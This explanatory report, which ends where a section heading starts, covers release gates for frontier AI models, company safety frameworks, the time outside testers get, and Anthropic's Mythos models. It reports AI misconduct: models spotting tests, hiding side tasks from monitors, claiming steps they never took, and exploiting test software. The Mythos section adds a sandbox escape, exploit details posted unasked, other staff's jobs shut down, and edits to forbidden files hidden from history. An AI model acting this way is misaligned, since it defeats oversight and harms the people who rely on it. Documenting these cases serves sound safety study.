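# What release gates for frontier AI models are meant to guarantee, and how unreleased models bear on deployed ones

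## What a release gate is and what it certifies

A release gate is the set of tests and the final decision that a new AI model must pass before people outside the company that built it may use it. Gates apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are meant to stop dangerous models, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon, from reaching the public without adequate protection. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on testing for such dangers, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

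The same companies also have models that only their own staff can use. A gate for one model establishes little about those others. Knowing how a developer makes a model and turns it into a product helps explain why.

### From training run to product

Development starts with pre-training. The developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). This adjusts the network's weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to behave.

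In post-training, developers teach the model how to behave by showing it examples of good work, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. They test the model and train it again until the results satisfy them, saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. One base model can therefore produce many checkpoints and several finished models. Models that share a base model form a family.

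A model's weights are only part of a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Four parts of the system matter for a release gate: the weights; the safeguards, such as trained refusals, monitoring, and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges; the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and permissions; and the access terms, which determine who may use the system and for what.

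The distinction has practical consequences. A system card is the document in which a company reports its tests of a model at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. In the previous pair, Fable 5 also included a second model. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, queries on some topics went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

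### The steps of a gate

Published policies follow roughly the same sequence of steps, though not every policy includes every step. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in seven. The biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, are a good worked example because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the numbers.

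Before testing, the company lists the severe harms it is worried about and sets a capability threshold for each, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds in biology. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or if it could carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

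The next step is elicitation, which tries to bring out the model's full ability so that the test does not understate it. This means weakening the safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may well know the answer. On some tests OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and on others it used a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual trained refusals. These adjustments can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% without adjustment and 90% with refusals counted as correct. The expert baseline, which OpenAI used as its indicative threshold, was 80%.

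The company next compares the results with the threshold. Astra passed three of the four indicative marks for High (two without the adjustment for refusals), and OpenAI decided to treat it as High. Astra reached none of the four marks for Critical. It came closest on a task of predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600.

OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound, because better prompting, more training or longer runs could bring out more ability. It also says that thresholds for the three newest of these tests were difficult to set, and it chose them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A score above a threshold is fairly good evidence that a model has the ability, but a score below it, including a near miss, is weaker evidence that the ability is absent. Some guidance therefore asks for a safety margin, but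 Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often leave it out.

Not every model needs the same amount of testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes three approaches. The least demanding compares a new model with one that the company has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that an attacker would need to cause serious harm, as OpenAI's laboratory questions do. A threat simulation has people work through much of an attack scenario in a safe form, with and without the model, and measures the difference. OpenAI used a comparison for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, and skipped the Critical biology tests because Luna had scored below an earlier model on all the High ones.

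Once a model crosses a threshold, evaluators have to consider whether its safeguards are adequate. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested a safeguarded version of Astra. The model allowed 95.3% of harmless requests and refused 82.9% of those it should have refused, so about one in six bad requests got through. OpenAI tolerates some leakage because it thinks an attacker would probably need tailored help at many steps, and that repeated attempts would run into refusals, blocks and bans. Much of the case for tolerating leakage depends on this hypothesis about attackers.

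Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If it is too high, the company should add protections and assess the risk again, or not release the model. The residual risk need not be zero. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra disclosed that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI still released the model.

Finally, someone decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal report on the safeguards went to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and the company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. The Frontier Model Forum recommends clear accountability for this decision and some separation between the people who assess a model and those who develop it, though all of them may still work for the company that wants to sell it.

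### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The thresholds above concern capability, which is whether a model can do something when someone tries hard to make it. Propensity is how often the model does it when it has the chance. A model can be capable of something and never do it when given the chance. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model faces a very hard hacking exercise with an unintended target, a "honeypot", within reach. Astra did not try to attack the honeypot on its own, but it was able to when researchers told it to.

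Capability matters most where the danger is a malicious user, because the user supplies the intent. For harm that a model causes unasked, propensity also matters, and it is harder to measure before release because it depends on the situations the model will encounter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one way to test a model in conditions closer to real use. The developer takes past conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next response, and checks that response for misbehaviour. This gives a predicted rate of misbehaviour, which the developer can compare with the rate observed after launch.

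OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost relative of Astra, using 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff. Automated labelling found 42 cases of more serious misbehaviour, compared with 66 for the previous model, and none at the highest severity. If a model does something with probability p on each task, the chance of never seeing it in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so finding no highest-severity cases in 50,319 tasks is still compatible with a true rate of around one in 17,000, or some 600 cases in ten million tasks. The calculation assumes that the simulated tasks resemble real ones and that the labelling misses nothing.

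A release gate also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish the two, and GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed signs of this in 4.76% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. A model could also misbehave so rarely that a test would probably miss it. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that frontier models can keep to surprisingly low rates of action, though much less reliably without an outside source of randomness. This finding about ability doesn't show whether any model would adopt such a strategy unprompted.

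### The guarantee and its conditions

Put together, these steps support a conclusion of the following form:

> The company judged, on the evidence available at that date, that offering this system to these users on these terms carried an acceptable risk of the listed harms.

Each part of the sentence is a condition, and changing any of them means that the judgement may no longer hold.

*This system* includes the harness as well as the model. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI put the same model into a new harness called dots, an always-on agent that works across a user's email, messages and other tools. OpenAI reran some tests and added new ones. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of runs in which the agent moderately exceeded its assignment rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, a pattern that tests with short tasks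 would probably have missed.

Who gets access, and on what terms, can matter even more. Under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a software flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers, it completed 92%. A judgement that standard access is safe for the general public therefore does not extend to offering the public Daybreak Blue access.

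*Acceptable* has no common meaning across the industry. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where a US regulator, rather than each manufacturer, sets the tolerable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies mostly apply their own criteria, often expressed in words rather than numbers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and still released the model.

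The listed harms differ from company to company. In METR's comparison, Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also included harmful manipulation and misalignment, among others. The same model could therefore pass both gates after being assessed for different sets of harms.

The *date* of a finding matters because the evidence can change, even after release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By September 3, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level. Later that month, after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly.

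Even when every condition holds, the guarantee doesn't cover other models or the period before release. GPT-6 Sol and Luna had the same types of data and training as Astra, yet OpenAI assessed them separately and placed both below Critical in cybersecurity. Before release, staff may already be using the model for research and coding. In July 2026 a test of unreleased OpenAI models led to harm at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and no release decision could have prevented it. Some companies have checks for internal use, but Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies make those decisions than about how they decide on releases.

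Developers may also test for harms that are not on the list, but those results don't decide whether a model crosses a catastrophic-risk threshold. Passing the gate also doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate in everyday use. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers than Mythos 5 but also more incorrect ones. A customer who wants reliable answers needs these results, which Anthropic reports separately from its judgement about catastrophic risk.

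### Four kinds of unreleased model

An unreleased model exists inside a company but is not available outside it. The term covers at least four situations, and how much an unreleased model's behaviour reveals about a deployed one depends a good deal on which applies.

An unreleased model may be an earlier checkpoint of a product. It then shares much of its training with the finished model, but later post-training may have improved or worsened the behaviour in question. During OpenAI's biology work, some interim checkpoints inferred how many correct answers a puzzle had from the name of a variable in the test software. This was good evidence of a flaw in the test, which OpenAI has since retired, but it does not establish that the released model would do the same.

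An upcoming product is a model that the company intends to release but that has not yet passed its release gate. Astra was in this position on August 7. Staff can still change such a model's training, safeguards or launch date based on what they learn about it.

A research prototype may never go through a release gate, because the company built it for experiments and does not intend to sell it. The experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 had not become a product when Bengio and colleagues described it. A prototype may share a base model or training methods with a product on sale, or it may share very little, and outsiders usually cannot tell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy of testing the protections on models it is not considering for external release, while allowing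 for their narrower availability. The paper gave that company a score of 25% for proof that its deployment measures are sufficient, partly because the company offered no such proof in advance.

The last case is a deployed model that the company runs with reduced safeguards, usually for a test. The weights are the ones customers use, and only the protections around them differ. OpenAI ran the honeypot exercise on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, without its production cyber safeguards. At its highest reasoning setting, the model went after the honeypot in 59.6% of cases. Customers do not use the model in that configuration, but the weights they use have the same tendency, and the safeguards are there to block it. A helpful-only version is a less direct guide to the product because its training, and therefore its weights, can differ.

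## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise before a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. The rules are largely voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. For unreleased models, the most important difference is whether the duties begin at release, when staff start using the model, or during training.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

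The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be version 2, dated April 15, 2025. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. No third version seems to have appeared since. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet new laws, but the company described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

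Version 2 covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold.

If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before deployment and strong security during development. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Version 2 does not specify the Critical safeguards, and until OpenAI has specified them, its rule is to halt further development. In 2025 the company had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Astra, the first model it rated Critical, apparently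 reached that level while OpenAI was still updating the framework.

The requirements at the High level differ by category. In biology, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model misbehaving before large-scale internal use, since a skilled hacking model might get past the company's monitoring. In self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only requirement listed at that level is security controls. That is little to require for a model that staff might use everywhere, although OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible further step if the model can also act on its own for long periods.

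The framework applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to major AI agents used only inside the company, if they substantially advance the frontier, and to existing products that change enough to make the earlier reports out of date. OpenAI can choose to assess a checkpoint during training if it expects severe risk before release. When it fine-tunes a model already judged below High, or distils it (trains another model on its outputs), the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have increased significantly.

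The decision goes through the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Staff run automated tests on each covered model and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those protections work and what risk remains. It can then recommend release, further testing or different terms.

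OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms. The board can reverse management's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and require reports.

These people judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal use but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, which leaves little to hold OpenAI to. For example, leadership could judge Astra's biology safeguards sufficient, despite the leakage that SecureBio measured, without breaking any numerical rule.

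OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would then have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

In 2026, OpenAI has gone beyond its written framework by requiring monitoring during reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, for its most capable models. According to Constantin, the monitors check every token (a short piece of text), are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and add about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI had not been running them on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do. Any safeguard that depends on a forecast of capability can be missing when it is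 needed if the forecast is too low.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still cited it as the current policy in mid-November. Its basic design dates from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its best-known promise.

Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 2.2, the last before version 3.0, set conditions that a model had to meet before Anthropic could "deploy or store" it (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, May 2025). Anthropic couldn't use a model internally without storing it, so this rule covered unreleased models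 as well as released ones.

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even such a team would be unlikely to get reliably around the safeguards or cause catastrophe by stealing the weights. That would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

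Anthropic describes its reason for the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An Anthropic executive similarly told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One critic, thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

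Anthropic's argument explains why a pause by one company might do little good, or even some harm. It is a weaker reason for dropping the promise when Anthropic did, because Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic says the situation looked likely enough to prepare for. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and the critics have a point that outsiders can now count on less.

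Part of the commitment survives, with conditions. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and it has fallen behind on safety. The policy contains no duty to delay when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which may well be the most likely case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

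Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it clarified in April (Anthropic, 2026), and it later did. According to Lotz, the company delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. They are evidence of what Anthropic is willing to do, but its competitors and the public have no assurance that it will do the same next time.

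### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced its old pause rule mainly with a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report isn't tied to a launch. It covers all of Anthropic's deployed models, and any model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each model, Anthropic describes the evidence, the protections and the remaining risk, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

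The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report and any resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

If Anthropic determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. By then staff may already have been using the model for some time. The policy therefore requires Anthropic to explain internal use, but there is no general requirement to satisfy anyone outside the company before that use starts. Anthropic does have its own review process before internal deployment, which its *Risk Report* (2026)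 for August covers.

That report covered two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, one of them already in heavy internal use, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic also has to report when its protections differed from what it had previously described. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that in August the company disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and downgraded a verdict from its February report. A release gate would probably not have revealed this lapse, because it wasn't in the product customers use.

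Outside review is compulsory when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also demand a review. Reviewers publish their views but have no veto. METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in both 2026 reports. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in the February report (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). For the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

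Anthropic meets that threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so progress would have to reach about 81-fold in a single year.

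On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, but readers don't have the forecasts needed to check the filing's claim.

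Anthropic does not have to stop when the threshold is met, but it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests, and publish the results with outside review. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, Critical self-improvement, is a much higher threshold. It requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

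### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

The head of Google DeepMind also doubts that any one company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. The company's Frontier Safety Framework still contains a condition for release. Google DeepMind has revised the framework several times since 2024, and later wording may differ from the third version, from September 2025. That version centres on "critical capability levels", levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. They cover help with weapons and cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration of AI research. Google's approach to the danger of models that resist human control is more exploratory.

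Google sets alert thresholds below the critical levels so that it has time to prepare. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level, although Google judged that the model had not reached the level itself. Such an alert partly addresses the near-miss problem seen in OpenAI's biology tests, because a score just below the critical level still has consequences.

Once a model reaches a critical level, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is now acceptable. One of the company's governance bodies must judge the argument adequate before the model's general release. The 2025 version of Google's framework extended these reviews, for abilities in AI research, to large-scale internal use, where a model could do harm without being released. Reviews for misuse by customers still take place before external launch.

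| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical ability in one of three categories | A report every three to six months, plus extra analyses for significantly more capable releases or riskier internal models | A critical capability level, with earlier alert thresholds |
| Scope | High: security in development and safeguards before release; in cybersecurity, also before large-scale internal use. Critical: safeguards during development | All deployed models, and internal models with significantly greater risks than those already covered | External release; for AI research abilities, also large-scale internal use |
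| Decision maker | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and Trust | A company governance body |
| Outside review | If OpenAI considers it warranted and suitable testers are available | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or if the Trust asks | At Google's discretion |
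| If protections fall short | High: no release. Critical: halt development | Disclose the shortfall; delay only in defined competitive situations, or by choice | No general release until the safety case is adequate |

### How long outside testers had

OpenAI's framework sets no minimum time for outside testing, and testers have often had to work quickly. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, quotes the periods that companies and testers have disclosed. METR evaluated GPT-5 over three weeks in 2025. It received a first checkpoint on July 10 and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before the release. METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released that November. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days, from April 2 to April 9, 2026.

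Some testers of Anthropic's models had less time. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, decided not to formally assess Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint 20 business days before release, but the evaluation took about 15. The other periods were much shorter.

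These figures come from research that miclchen did with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked, and miclchen advises readers to verify them in the original documents. Many companies never disclose how long testers had, so the list may not be typical of the industry. A tester who receives a model a week before launch may also spend part of that week setting it up, which leaves less time for testing. A prepared set of questions can be run in a few days, but building new experiments or following up strange behaviour can take much longer, so short tests tend to focus on dangers that someone already knows how to measure.

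### Why the tested model may not be the released one

Time pressure also affects which model outside testers see. A developer may continue post-training until shortly before launch. If testers waited for the final weights, their results would come too late to influence the release decision, so the developer gives them an earlier checkpoint. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint. The outside testers of GPT-4o saw several snapshots from different stages of training and safeguard development.

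Later training can raise a model's abilities, in which case the earlier test understates the danger. It can also make the model refuse more harmful requests or introduce new unwanted behaviour. The released product may have classifiers and access limits that the testers never encountered. An outside finding about an early checkpoint is therefore useful evidence about the released model, but it is weaker evidence of propensity than of capability, because further post-training can change a model's behaviour without changing much of its knowledge.

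Developers sometimes deliberately test a version that differs from the public one. OpenAI, for example, uses helpful-only versions to test for dangerous abilities, and those tests cannot measure how often the public version would refuse.

Companies could narrow the gap by running the same short set of automated tests on the checkpoint that outside testers received and on the final model, and publishing both results. OpenAI already promises to run automated capability tests on every covered model before deployment, so much of the work for its models would be repeating those tests on the earlier checkpoint. Similar scores would be some evidence that the outside testers' findings on capability also apply to the final model. If the scores rose sharply, the outside testers would need to test the model again before release.

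## Anthropic's Mythos models: held back in April 2026, released with safeguards in June

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations for defensive work. The company considered the model much better than any earlier Claude model at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. Its staff had already been using versions of the model for six weeks. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses.

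### A one-day check before internal use

Anthropic had let staff use new versions of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. This included use in coding tools that let a model act on company computers with limited supervision. Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour check before staff could use it, because the company worried that a misaligned model could do damage from inside Anthropic's systems.

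For that day, only a small group could use the model. Researchers ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They had another AI system probe the model for misbehaviour in simulated scenarios, checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to see how it would respond. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive encryption keys. Research leaders reviewed the results, and staff got access on February 24.

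The model had refused to steal the weights or the keys, and the testers found no sign of consistent hidden goals. But they found that it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not.

More serious problems appeared once staff were using the model. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a locked-down computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it shut down everyone's similar jobs despite a warning to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions tried to hide an action they appeared to recognise as forbidden. One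 edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the project's history.

Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it gave them to staff, and that the one-day check missed the most concerning behaviour. This was partly because the behaviour was rare. Even Anthropic's full automated audit, with 2,300 sessions, would have only about a 2% chance of catching something that happens once in 100,000 interactions. The real odds are probably better, because the audit's scenarios are designed to provoke misbehaviour. But the automated tester was also poor at imitating the very long working sessions in which this kind of incident happened. Letting in more people would have added variety, but it would also have exposed the company to the model before the check was over. Anthropic still thinks the check was worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

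All the severe incidents involved versions that predated some of Anthropic's most effective changes to training. The incidents are good evidence of the risks the company took during those six weeks, but weaker evidence about the model its partners received in April. Anthropic saw no clear case of the final version concealing what it had done, though that version still took reckless shortcuts in lower-stakes situations.

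### Better behaved and more dangerous

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger, because people hire skilled guides for harder climbs. Staff gave Mythos Preview harder tasks, more access and less supervision than earlier models, so its rare failures could do more harm.

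Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It dealt almost entirely with internal use, since Anthropic was already relying heavily on the model for coding and generating data. It considered six ways a misaligned model could do harm from that position, including sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code and copying its weights to an outside server. A release gate concerned only with customers would have missed all six. Anthropic left out harm through customers because so few had access.

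The rating depended on the model's apparent lack of harmful goals and on Anthropic's ability to catch it if it misbehaved. There are reasons for caution about both. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity suggested that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The company also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk with this model, but wrote that the same standard of work would be inadequate for more capable ones. When Anthropic later raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, it cited increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

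### Why only selected organisations got it

Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could turn a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The model did so very reliably, exploiting four separate flaws, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

In a test by outside testers, an early version successfully attacked a simulated company network, which no other frontier model had done. The testers estimated that the task would take an expert more than ten hours. The model failed against a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found that the model improved on earlier ones, most of all in attacks with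 many stages. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to hold the model back, and Anthropic judged under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low. It restricted access because the skills that help defenders find and fix flaws would also help attackers, and it wanted defenders to have them first. Because Anthropic made this decision outside the formal gate, nobody could have predicted it from the policy alone.

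The restricted programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block suspicious ones, because legitimate security work can look like an attack. The main protections were therefore the choice of partners and the terms they agreed to. By June 2, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

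### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Some observers suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities, because a company benefits when customers believe its model is uniquely powerful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes between two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software, and exploiting it to make the software do something it shouldn't.

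For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single score for each model and plotted the scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two ranges overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Epoch considered Mythos Preview clearly better.

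The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch had no suitable benchmark, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The startup AISLE claimed that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

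Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Other AI tools had already searched the code and may have left little to find, so curl is a weak test of how Mythos Preview compares with them on fresh code. Epoch concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but its practical advantage over earlier models was unclear. Its main benefits were probably fewer false alarms and better judgments about which flaws mattered.

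The review also explains part of the disagreement over whether GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 roughly matched an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, but the version that partners received in April was much stronger. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the April version completed an attack on a simulated network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed. The outside results in Anthropic's system card came from an early version, so they may understate the capabilities of the version partners received.

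### The public version

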